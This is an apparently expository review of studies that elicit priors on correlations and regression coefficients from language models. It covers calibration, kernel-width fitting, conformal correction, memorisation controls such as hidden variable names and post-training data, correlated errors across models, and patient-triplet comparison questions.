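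Coverage means little unless we also know how wide the intervals are. Statisticians call a forecast sharp if its distribution is narrow. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Information content combines the two requirements in one number. For a single bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred at a distance $e$ from the reference value, it is

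$$\ln\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right) + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

ignoring the cut-off at −1 and 1. A narrow curve lowers the first term but raises the second, which grows with the square of the error.

| Error of the estimate | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.88 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 3.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 16.62 | 1.13 |

The narrow curve is better when the estimate is off by only 0.1, but one error of 0.6 cancels its gains from about 17 such estimates. The uniform prior always scores 0.69.

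### How the kernel width was fitted

To choose the width of the bell curves in the Logit-based Calibrated Prior, Gong and Castro Fernandez took a random sample of 300 real correlations that weren't in the benchmark and minimised the average information content:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300} -\ln f_\sigma(r_i).$$

The result was 0.4, and they used it for every pair.

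The formula for a single bell curve shows what this number measures. If we average it over many pairs and set its derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero, the best width satisfies

$$\sigma^{*2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2.$$

The best width is the root mean square error, a kind of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. This is only roughly true for the actual prior, which has several curves and a cut-off. Still, 0.4 is essentially a measure of how wrong GPT-4o tends to be, which the researchers found by comparing its answers with real data.

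They compared the result with two priors that had no such correction. The first, a Gaussian, follows Capstick and colleagues' AutoElicit method and takes its mean and standard deviation directly from GPT-4o's text output. The other uses the same token probabilities as the fitted prior but sets the kernel width with Scott's rule, a standard formula based on the spread of the candidate values.

| Prior | Standard deviation of each curve | Coverage of 95% intervals | Information content |
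|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | 92.3% | 0.69 |
| Gaussian, stated by GPT-4o | 0.10 (median) | 49.1% | 4.10 |
| Kernels, Scott's rule | 0.08 (median) | 59.9% | 1.73 |
| Kernels, fitted width | 0.40 (fixed) | 89.2% | 0.27 |

The two kernel priors differ only in width and have the same sign accuracy. The fitting therefore accounts for all of the increase in coverage from 59.9% to 89.2%.

Much of that increase came from very wide intervals. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives an interval about 0.4 wide. A single curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives one about 1.5 wide for an estimate of 0 and 1.2 wide for an estimate of 0.6, though the full range of possible correlations is only 2 wide. The extra width was worthwhile, judging by information content. The fitted prior's density at the true correlation was typically 1.5 times the uniform prior's. The Gaussian prior's was about one-thirtieth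 of the uniform prior's, so an analyst would do better with no prior than with the one GPT-4o states.

The fitted prior still falls short of 95% coverage, perhaps because GPT-4o gets the sign wrong for about a fifth of the pairs, which produces more large errors than a bell curve allows for. Also, the fitting minimises information content rather than the gap in coverage.

### A standard deviation of 0.1

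For the Gaussian prior, GPT-4o was prompted to give a correlation and a standard deviation "as a measure of uncertainty". It gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,552 of the 2,096 pairs (74%), although some relationships are much easier to guess than others.

Gong and Castro Fernandez gave a language model 50 pairs of columns named with random strings, such as "abc123". It predicted a correlation of exactly zero for all 50, which is a sensible guess when the names mean nothing. But for 46 of them it gave a standard deviation of 0.1, which amounts to 95% confidence that the correlation lies between about −0.2 and 0.2. A uniform prior from −1 to 1, which describes ignorance more reasonably, has a standard deviation of 0.58.

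The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o reporting the wrong kind of uncertainty. Suppose size and rent correlate at 0.7 across all apartments in a city. One sample of 100 apartments might give 0.66 and another 0.75, even if we know the city's correlation exactly. This is sampling variation, also called aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know which city the data come from may also wonder whether the correlation is closer to 0.4 or 0.8. A description of the city can reduce this lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. A prior for judging surprise should mainly express epistemic uncertainty.

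If two normally distributed variables are unrelated, the correlation in a sample of $n$ observations has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For 100 observations this is 0.1005, very close to GPT-4o's usual answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what sample size it had assumed, it answered 100 in all 50 cases.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the perfect score suggests. One hundred is an obvious number to give when someone asks for a sample size, and GPT-4o may have come up with it only in response to the question. The explanation also fits the real variables poorly. For a true correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation is approximately

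$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

so with 100 observations it falls to 0.05 for a correlation of 0.7 and to 0.02 for one of 0.9. A model that was really estimating sampling variation should give smaller values for strong relationships. GPT-4o's 0.1 looks more like a habitual answer, whatever its origin. Either way, it isn't a judgement about how much GPT-4o knows about a particular pair.

Newer models respond differently. When Zou and Liu removed the variable names from their regression problems, Claude Opus 4.7 stated a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.5. These numbers are for regression coefficients, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's, but they are much more suitable for variables with no names.

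Even with real variable names, the models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. Claude's 95% intervals covered all ten coefficients on a diabetes data set but only four of ten on a breast cancer data set. Gemini's covered nine of ten on the diabetes data and one of ten on the breast cancer data.

A clearer prompt doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with a particular set of health conditions. They told the models to express uncertainty about the population figure, not variation between individuals. The models were still overconfident on company finance and health, and underconfident on wages. Greater stated uncertainty was a useful sign of a larger error on health, but not reliably on finance or wages.

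### Coverage in the invented worlds

In the contextual contradiction test, the fitted prior covered 78 of the 84 reversed correlations (92.9%). Gong and Castro Fernandez describe this as strong calibration, but they list 92.3% for the uniform prior, which has no information about any of the worlds. The 92.3% can't come from these 84 pairs, because 77 of 84 is 91.7% and 78 is 92.9%. It matches the uniform prior's coverage on the full benchmark, so they probably carried it over from there.

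A prior unaffected by the context can also cover the reversed value. Suppose a real correlation is 0.3 and GPT-4o's prior is a single bell curve centred at 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and cut off at −1 and 1. If an invented context reverses the correlation to −0.3 but doesn't change the prior, the 95% interval still runs from −0.49 to 0.91, which includes −0.3. If the real correlation and the centre of the prior are both 0.6, the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.97 and misses −0.6.

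| Reversed value | Centre of the prior | 95% interval | Covered? | Information content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.3 (ignores the context) | −0.49 to 0.91 | Yes | 1.09 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 (follows the context) | −0.91 to 0.49 | Yes | −0.04 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 (ignores the context) | −0.21 to 0.97 | No | 4.33 |
| −0.6 | −0.6 (follows the context) | −0.97 to 0.21 | Yes | −0.17 |

Coverage detects recall only for stronger correlations, above about 0.4 if the model recalls the real value exactly. Information content distinguishes recall from use of the context for both the weaker and the stronger correlation. A model that ignores the context scores worse than the uniform prior's 0.69 even for the weaker one. GPT-4o's average information content of 0.25 in the invented worlds is therefore better evidence than its coverage that it used the prompt.

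We can roughly estimate the coverage of a model that relied only on recall. The uniform prior's error on the 84 pairs averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If its estimate is always zero, these figures describe the strengths of the correlations themselves, and they fit an even spread between 0.1 and 1. On that assumption, a model that recalled every real correlation exactly would cover about 28 of the 84 reversed values, and one that always answered zero would cover about 60. GPT-4o covered 78, well above both, which counts against pure recall, though sign accuracy already shows this more directly.

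The kernel width is also a problem. Gong and Castro Fernandez warn that researchers should refit it whenever the model, the prompt or the task changes. They use a different prompt for the invented worlds but describe no new fit. They couldn't have fitted the width properly, because the invented worlds have no real correlations to fit it to.

For the same reason, the 92.9% doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) defines calibration as consistency between forecasts and observations, but the reference values here were assigned, not observed. An interval from −0.97 to 0.21 covers an assigned value of −0.6 but would also have covered −0.3 or 0, so the 92.9% gives little information about whether the assigned strengths were reasonable.

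### Intervals that models state themselves

Other researchers have found that models' own intervals are too narrow for many kinds of quantities. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each correct answer is a power of ten, and the models give a range of powers. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the correct answer 65% of the time.

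The models also failed to adjust their intervals to the requested confidence level. GPT-4o mini's intervals covered 63% of the answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The main comparison used small, cheap models that are now old.

Epstein and colleagues also tried building intervals from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities, as the Logit-based Calibrated Prior does. This raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% for the three levels. To check whether the improvement was worth the extra width, they used the Winkler score, which for an interval from $L$ to $U$ and a true answer $y$ is

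$$(U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. If $y$ is inside the interval, the distance is zero and the score is the interval's width. Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, the score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 even though coverage rose by 22 percentage points. The score improved at the two stricter levels, where misses are penalized more heavily.

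In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models and found even lower coverage. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, about 400 or so population statistics on health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Among these models, the larger ones did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

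The wording of the questions may explain part of this. In one example, Hobor and colleagues ask what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious and request "a 95% confidence interval". In a published survey, a confidence interval normally expresses sampling variation. With 1,000 respondents, it would extend at most about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate. A model that imitates such a report would give a narrow interval however little information it has about Germans. Hobor and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would involve the same confusion that Gong and Castro Fernandez suspect in GPT-4o.

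Across the models that can reason before answering, higher reasoning effort widened the intervals but had no significant effect on coverage or accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because models often gave no valid answer at low effort, so the results for different effort levels cover different questions.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) found some benefit from reasoning. They tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers. The coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort, at 78%. The models had background information for each question in this test, which may have given them more to reason about than in the test by Hobor and colleagues, where they had only the questions.

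In the main test, models could also search a collection of news articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%, below 90% for every model, but newer models generally did better than their predecessors. All models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off, relative to the true value. So although the intervals are too narrow overall, they contain some information about which answers are less reliable.

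### Correcting the intervals afterwards

A method called conformal prediction can repair coverage without changing the model. It uses questions with known answers to measure how far the model's intervals miss, then widens new intervals accordingly. The version that Epstein and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Collect the model's intervals for $n$ questions with known answers.
2. For each question, calculate $s_i = \max(L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i)$. This is the distance by which the interval misses the answer, or a negative number if the answer is well inside.
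3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 questions and a 95% target, it is the 95th.
4. Add this score to the upper end of every new interval and subtract it from the lower end.

If the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, the corrected intervals contain the true answer at least 95% of the time on average. This correction brought the models in FermiEval close to their target levels and cut the average Winkler score for 99% intervals by more than half.

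Hobor and colleagues used a version that multiplies the width of each interval instead of adding a fixed amount, and it brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. They report that the intervals had to expand two to five times, but their formula implies more, because it extends the interval by two to five times its original width on each side of the estimate. With a factor of 2, an interval from 20% to 26% around an estimate of 23% becomes 11% to 35%, which is four times as wide.

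The guarantee applies only to the average over many questions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case if the data can have any continuous distribution. A correction that works on average may therefore make intervals too wide for easy pairs, such as apartment size and rent, and too narrow for obscure ones. A correction based on real tables also has no guarantee for questions about an invented world, because they are a different kind of question.

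*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes a calibration level, which is a property of a model, from a calibration method, which is a procedure applied to its output afterwards. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right.

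The Logit-based Calibrated Prior is made by calibrating GPT-4o's output after it is generated, so its coverage of 89.2% mainly shows that GPT-4o's errors on the benchmark were about as large as its errors on the 300 correlations used for fitting. That coverage is useful to an analyst, who needs a reliable prior and may not care where the reliability comes from, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o can identify which of its estimates are likely to be wrong.

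GPT-4o's token probabilities might still contribute something, because the prior is wider when they are spread over several distant values. One could measure this by centering a single bell curve on the number GPT-4o wrote and fitting its width on the same 300 correlations. If this simpler prior had the same information content, the token probabilities would add nothing. Gong and Castro Fernandez don't report this comparison. They argue against using a bell curve because a statistical test rejected that shape for 2,095 of the 2,096 pairs, but almost any smooth curve would fail such a test because GPT-4o tends to write round numbers. The Gaussian prior's poor coverage could be due entirely to its standard deviation of 0.1.

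## Hidden names, swapped descriptions, new data and indirect questions

Zou and Liu used four designs that don't rely on an invented world. They hid the variables' names, swapped their descriptions, used data recorded after the model was trained, and set problems whose answers follow from a formula. They asked the model for regression coefficients instead of correlations, but the same controls would work for correlations too.

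The prompt addressed the model as an expert statistician. It described the data set in general terms and listed the variables with a short description of each, but contained no data. For every variable, the model gave a best guess at the coefficient, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason. Claude Opus 4.7 produced estimates for five data sets. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, produced them for all 28 problems, and three of the four designs use only this model.

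### Hidden names

For the hidden-name control, Zou and Liu renamed the variables "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, gave them all the same empty description, and replaced the description of the data set with an uninformative sentence. Claude then estimated zero every time, and Gemini estimated zero or close to it on all 28 problems.

The information in the models' usual estimates must therefore come from the names and descriptions. A useful prior can't come only from the format of the prompt, the order of the variables or a general tendency to give moderate positive numbers. But number recall, association recall and inference from a remembered mechanism all need the names. Without the names, all three would give an estimate of zero, so the control can't distinguish between them.

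A model might also have a better guess than zero but prefer a cautious answer. Zou and Liu tested this by repeating the control with Gemini and forbidding it to fall back on zero. The forced guesses had the right sign 52% of the time, about what chance would give. They mostly depended on a variable's place in the list. The guess for the first variable was always positive, the second was negative in 94% of replies, the third positive in 95% and the fourth negative in 83%. This pattern can look like knowledge when it happens to match the data. In the California housing and breast cancer data, the first variable has a strong positive effect, and the forced guesses correlated at 0.63 and 0.66 with the estimates for named variables.

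When a model does worse after the names are hidden, the drop doesn't show how much of its earlier success came from memorised equations and how much from sensible use of the names. *LLM-ACES* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, could find the equations behind measurements of changing systems. Generic labels made the task harder, and the paper treats the version without names as a fairer test because it reduces memorised shortcuts. Hiding the names probably does reduce them, but a name such as "predator population" would also help someone who had never seen the equation.

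Hiding names is also a weaker safeguard when the prompt contains data. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) had models fill in missing values from public tables or pick the genuine row out of five. They found signs of earlier exposure to four of the eight tables. In one version they replaced the names and categories with codes but kept the structure of the rows, so a model could still recognise a table from its numbers. Zou and Liu's prompts contain no rows, so a model has nothing to recognise once the names are hidden.

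### Descriptions on the wrong columns

Zou and Liu also tested what happens when the prompt keeps its meaning but attaches it to the wrong columns. They gave the eight columns of a table of New York house sales neutral names, and moved the descriptions so that every column had a wrong one. For each rearrangement, they calculated

$$D = r_{\text{description}} - r_{\text{column}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{description}}$ is the correlation between Gemini's new and original estimates when they are matched by description, and $r_{\text{column}}$ is the correlation when they are matched by column. A made-up example with three columns shows the calculation.

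| Column | Original description | Original estimate | New description | New estimate if the model follows descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Floor area | 0.5 | Building age | −0.2 |
| B | Building age | −0.2 | Number of units | 0.1 |
| C | Number of units | 0.1 | Floor area | 0.5 |

The old and new estimates have a correlation of 1 when matched by description and −0.5 when matched by column, so $D$ is 1.5. If the model ignored the descriptions, $D$ would be negative about as often as positive.

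$D$ was positive in all 20 rearrangements, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Zou and Liu also tried moving only some of the descriptions, and the more they moved, the less the estimates followed the original columns.

This rules out the possibility that Gemini recognised the whole data set and reproduced a memorised list of coefficients in their usual order. Gemini could still be using memory for single variables, because the words "floor area" can trigger the same association with price wherever they appear in the list.

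The result changed when the columns kept their real names and only the descriptions were shuffled. On 17 of the 28 problems, Gemini's estimates were nearly the same as with the correct descriptions, with a median correlation of at least 0.90. Gemini apparently relied more on names than on descriptions when the two conflicted. One exception was a data set on the energy efficiency of buildings, whose columns are called X1 to X8. Its estimates followed the shuffled descriptions, and in the worst case, predictions using the resulting prior were 53% worse than those using a standard prior centred on zero.

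Relying on the name can be reasonable. A person who saw a column called "income" described as "distance from the equator" would suspect an error in the documentation. But the finding matters for tests with invented contexts, because a familiar variable name may shift an estimate towards the real-world relationship even when the text around it has changed.

Swapped descriptions show that a model responds to content, which is different from showing that the content helps. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, separate these two effects. Let $Q$ be a model's predictive performance, with higher values better. Then

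$$Q_{\text{true}} - Q_{\text{swapped}} = (Q_{\text{true}} - Q_{\text{hidden}}) + (Q_{\text{hidden}} - Q_{\text{swapped}}).$$

The first term on the right is the benefit of true names over hidden ones, and the second is the harm done by wrong names. On a credit-risk data set, an earlier model, TabLLM, scored 0.066 higher with true names than with swapped ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But it scored 0.003 lower with true names than with hidden ones, so the whole difference came from the harm done by swapping them. Sheem and colleagues examined 18 published claims that such knowledge improves prediction and found only one with a control that clearly isolated the improvement.

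Zou and Liu tested both hidden names and swapped descriptions. On the New York data, the ordinary prior's prediction error was about 10% lower than that of a standard zero-centred prior, while the swapped-description prior's was about 10% higher. Comparing true with swapped descriptions therefore makes the model's knowledge look about twice as useful as it is. The ordinary prior's error was 5.7% lower than the hidden-name prior's.

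Another control scrambles the model's answers instead of changing the prompt. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, took coefficients from a language model and either assigned them to the wrong variables or gave them random signs. These placebo priors keep the overall size of the original coefficients, so they should have done as well as the real prior if any moderately large numbers would help. Langseth and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the prior's information about particular variables. However, this test cannot distinguish memorised coefficients from inferred ones.

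### House sales recorded after training

To rule out memorised data, Zou and Liu collected 1,434 sales of small residential buildings that New York City recorded between 20 May and 30 June 2026. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the coefficients of eight variables in a regression that predicts the logarithm of the price. The model couldn't have seen any of these sales, because Google lists its knowledge cutoff as January 2025 and the researchers gave it no search tool.

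With 20 observed sales, predictions using Gemini's prior had 5.8% less error (95% interval 3.5% to 8.0%) than those using the best conventional prior, which was centred on zero and took its width from the data. The advantage shrank to 3.4% with 35 sales and 2.2% with 50, and disappeared with 100. It came largely from unusual houses, since the two priors predicted equally well on houses within the normal range of the training sample. Gemini's prior also brought the coefficients 25% closer to those estimated from all 1,434 sales.

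These results rule out memory of the rows or of a coefficient for this particular data set, but not memory of general patterns. Larger houses sold for more in New York long before 2026, and a great deal of text about property mentions it. If a relationship stays the same for decades, new data can't show whether a model recalled it or worked it out.

Zou and Liu also replaced Gemini's estimates with slopes calculated from all the sales, one variable at a time, and fitted the prior's width in the same way for both. The prediction errors were nearly equal, at 1.019 with Gemini's estimates and 1.009 with the calculated slopes. On standardised variables, such a slope equals the correlation, so Gemini's estimates were about as useful as the actual correlation between each variable and the price. This is good evidence that a model can supply useful correlations for new data, provided that the new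 data resemble the old.

A more demanding test would use a relationship that changed after the model was trained, for example because a new tax made large houses less attractive. If the prompt describes the tax, a model that uses the description should adjust its estimate, while a model that relies only on memory should give the old one.

### Coefficients that follow from a formula

Zou and Liu generated three more data sets from known formulas for the pressure lost as a fluid flows through a pipe, the speed at which small particles sink in a liquid, and a firm's production costs. The prompt described the setting and the range of each variable but didn't give the formula. Some variables had no effect on the outcome. No training text can contain the coefficients, because they depend on ranges the researchers chose.

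The particle problem shows why. Stokes' law gives the sinking speed as

$$v = \frac{g\, d^2\, (\rho_p - \rho_f)}{18\,\mu},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $d$ the particle's diameter, $\rho_p - \rho_f$ the difference in density between particle and liquid, and $\mu$ the liquid's viscosity. If we take logarithms, the formula becomes a sum in which diameter has a weight of 2, density difference a weight of 1 and viscosity a weight of −1. The standardised coefficients also depend on how much each quantity varies. If the three logarithms vary independently and equally, the coefficients are 0.82, 0.41 and −0.41. If the logarithm of viscosity varies three times as much as the others, they become 0.53, 0.27 and −0.80. The signs follow from the formula alone, but the sizes require a calculation with the ranges.

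Gemini got the sign right for every variable that mattered and estimated exactly zero for every variable that didn't. Its estimates correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the true coefficients but were noticeably wrong in size. With 20 observations, its prior beat the best conventional prior by 5.4% and 7.2% on two problems and tied on the third, but with 50 it had no advantage.

The high correlations add little to the result for signs and zeros. Suppose the particle problem had one irrelevant variable, and a program answered 1, 1, −1 and 0. These answers would correlate at 0.94 with the coefficients in the first case above and at 0.97 with those in the second, even though the program had no information about the coefficients' sizes.

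Zou and Liu conclude that the model reasons about signs and zeros but not about magnitudes. The design rules out recall of the coefficients, but the model could have recalled the signs, because many textbooks cover Stokes' law and often explain that larger particles sink faster and that thicker liquids slow them down. The exact zeros are somewhat better evidence of reasoning, since textbooks rarely list everything that doesn't affect sinking speed, but a model could also answer zero whenever it remembers no connection. An invented law with unfamiliar quantities would better test whether the model can derive a sign.

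### Why repeated agreement is weak evidence

If Claude and Gemini both estimate 0.7, or if one of them answers 0.7 twenty times, the agreement adds little reason to trust the number, because their errors are not independent. Zou and Liu subtracted the true coefficients from each set of estimates and correlated the resulting errors. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the prompt and the two companies' models.

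Suppose each estimate of a coefficient has a shared error $b$ and an independent error with standard deviation $s$. For the average of $K$ estimates,

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}.$$

If $b$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.1, the typical error is 0.316 for a single estimate and 0.301 for the average of 20. Averaging more answers reduces the independent part of the error but not the shared part.

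Gemini's real answers behaved this way. On the diabetes data, the distance between its average estimates and the true coefficients was 0.72 with either one answer or 20. On a partly simulated version of the California data, the distance rose from 1.15 to 1.16. Treating the 20 answers as independent evidence made the prior much too confident. The share of coefficients inside its 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10% on the diabetes data, and from 42% to zero on the California data.

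Langseth and colleagues asked a language model 50 times for coefficients for the Boston house-price data. For four of the eleven variables, its estimate was identical every time. Estimates this stable could still be inaccurate.

Some of the shared error comes from the models' tendency to report each variable's effect on its own. In the earlier rent example, two models that answer 0.7 for the number of rooms, instead of −0.11, are both about 0.81 too high. They would make the same error even if they had learned about apartments from entirely different texts, because both report the effect of rooms on its own.

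Zou and Liu checked this on the partly simulated California data by removing the part of each error that lies in the direction of this confusion. The correlations between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. But they stayed at 0.96 or higher on a test problem with randomly chosen coefficients. The true values in that problem were unrelated to the variables' names, so any two models that made the same sensible guess also made the same error.

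Asking about plain correlations avoids the confusion between separate and joint effects, so models' errors may be less alike. Zou and Liu didn't test this. They also didn't compare two top-tier models, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a lightweight one.

Studies of other tasks also find shared errors, though weaker ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models had more errors in common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors correlate at $\rho$, then

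$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each get the sign of a correlation wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 4% of pairs and both right on 64%, so about 6% of the signs they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they are both wrong on 18.4% and both right on 78.4%, so 19% of the signs they agree on are wrong, and asking the second model hardly helps. Choosing models from different families may not solve the problem. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, based on the models' internal activations, doing so lowered the error correlation only from 0.36 to 0.26.

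### Comparing three patients

All these designs ask the model to state a number. In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) instead infer a correlation from many small decisions the model makes. They argue that a directly stated number may come from a single remembered sentence, and that a model may not act on the relationship it states.

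Each question describes three patients. It gives the value of one variable, such as lung function, for all three, but the value of a second variable only for Patient 3. The model has to infer the missing values and decide whether Patient 3 is more similar to Patient 1 or Patient 2. All values are in standard deviations from the population average.

Suppose the first variable is −0.5 for Patient 1 and 0.5 for Patient 2. If the model treats the two variables as correlated at 0.6, it should infer values of −0.3 and 0.3 for the second. Patient 3 has −0.2 on the first variable, which is closer to Patient 1, and 1.0 on the second, which is closer to Patient 2, and is closer to Patient 2 overall. With Patient 3's first value held at −0.2, the closer match switches from Patient 1 to Patient 2 when the second value rises above 0.33. If the correlation were 0.3, the switch would happen at 0.67, and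 if it were zero, the second variable would never change the match. The switching point therefore contains information about the correlation the model assumes.

Kabus and colleagues vary Patient 3's two values, $x$ and $y$, over a grid and ask each question three to six times. They then fit a logistic regression, a standard model for choices between two options:

$$P(\text{Patient 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2y)}}.$$

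The slopes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure how strongly each variable influences the choice. In the example, a model that compares straight-line distances switches from one patient to the other where $x + \rho y = 0$, so the ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ equals the correlation $\rho$.

In practice, the ratio also depends on the variables' units and on how much weight the model gives each one. Kabus and colleagues therefore repeat the questions with the variables' roles reversed and multiply the two ratios:

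$$\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\times\frac{\beta_2'}{\beta_1'} \approx \rho^2.$$

The primes mark the slopes from the reversed questions. The square root of the product gives the size of the correlation, and the ratios give its sign. If one ratio is too large because of the units, the other is too small by the same factor, so their product doesn't change.

Unequal weights don't always cancel. If the model gives more weight to lung function in both versions, the effects cancel. If it gives less weight to whichever variable it had to infer, both ratios are too small. The second case follows from the researchers' own account, in which Patient 3's first value is a noisy measurement and the second value provides a less direct estimate of the same thing. For standardised variables with noise variance $\sigma^2$, each ratio is then

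$$\rho\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1-\rho^2},$$

which is always closer to zero than $\rho$ itself, unless the correlation is perfect. With a true value of 0.6 and a noise variance of 1, the method would return 0.37. With a noise variance of 0.25, it would return 0.17. Kabus and colleagues acknowledge that the step from slopes to correlations depends on their assumptions. The signs are therefore more trustworthy than the sizes.

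They applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with variables from multiple sclerosis and the lung disease COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). The logistic model fitted the answers well. Many estimates are medically plausible, such as correlations of 0.68 to 0.73 among three measures of how fast a patient can breathe out. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gave a similar pattern with slightly weaker correlations.

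However, some of the estimates contradict one another. The share of air that a patient can breathe out in the first second correlates at 0.67 with how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. Gas transfer correlates at 0.75 with total lung capacity. In any data set with these two correlations, the one between the first and third variables must be at least

$$0.67\times0.75-\sqrt{(1-0.67^2)(1-0.75^2)} \approx 0.01.$$

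The method's estimate is −0.55. Each figure may be reasonable for some group of patients, but no single group could have all three. This may be because the model's estimates for different pairs reflect different kinds of patients. Obstructive diseases tend to enlarge the lungs and slow airflow, whereas restrictive diseases shrink the lungs and impair gas transfer, and the prompt presents the model as a specialist in both.

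The prompt also includes the statement that clinical variables "tend to be highly correlated", which could strengthen the second variable's influence on the choices. Kabus and colleagues report no comparison with a prompt that omits this statement.

### Different groups of patients

To see whether the estimates depend on context, Kabus and colleagues added descriptions of patient groups, with the average values of selected variables. The three lung disease groups were patients at a clinic for people with a long history of smoking, city residents exposed to polluted air, and patients at a rural obesity clinic. The three multiple sclerosis groups were patients with recent relapses, patients with progressive disease, and patients with a long history of accumulated damage.

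The estimates did change. As part of a search for possible causes, the researchers tested whether each relationship stayed constant across the three groups. With only one predictor, this test checks whether a correlation is the same in all groups. Of the 27 correlations tested this way, 17 differed significantly at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. For example, the correlation between smoking history and the share of air breathed out in the first second differed between groups, but the one between smoking history and gas transfer didn't.

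These tests treat the model's answers as independent. Repeated answers to nearly identical questions are unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger and some of the 17 differences may not be real.

Kabus and colleagues also asked for the correlations directly, 50 times for each case. The answers had standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.3 and, for most pairs, overlapped heavily between patient groups. For air pollution and total lung capacity, some answers clustered around a positive value and others around a negative one. The triplet method's 95% intervals were narrower and its estimates varied more between groups, so the researchers consider it less noisy and more sensitive to context.

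The comparison favours the triplet method because it compares the spread of single direct answers with the uncertainty of an estimate fitted to hundreds of decisions. If the direct answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.03. Averages could therefore differ clearly between groups even when the individual answers overlap. A fairer test would use the same number of questions for both methods.

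A narrow interval also doesn't make an estimate correct. Kabus and colleagues describe their results as the correlations implied by the model and check them against medical knowledge rather than patient data from the described groups.

### Using the description or recalling the literature

The estimates may have changed between patient groups because the model updated them using the information in the prompt. For instance, it could have reasoned that smoking varies little among heavy smokers and therefore explains less of the difference in their lung function. But the description could also have changed the estimates by leading the model to recall associations from studies of similar patients, since there is a large medical literature on smokers with COPD, people with obesity and patients with progressive multiple sclerosis.

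Some of the differences between groups could also come from where the questions fall on the scale. One group's average smoking history is 1.5 standard deviations above the population average, so if the questions still use values around zero, they describe people who are unusual for that group. In a separate check, Kabus and colleagues found that moving the compared values more than about one standard deviation from the centre usually pulled the estimates towards zero.

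The descriptions don't determine a correct answer either. Adding the same amount to everyone's smoking history changes the average but not the correlation. The correlation changes if the spread or the relationship itself changes, and the descriptions specify neither.

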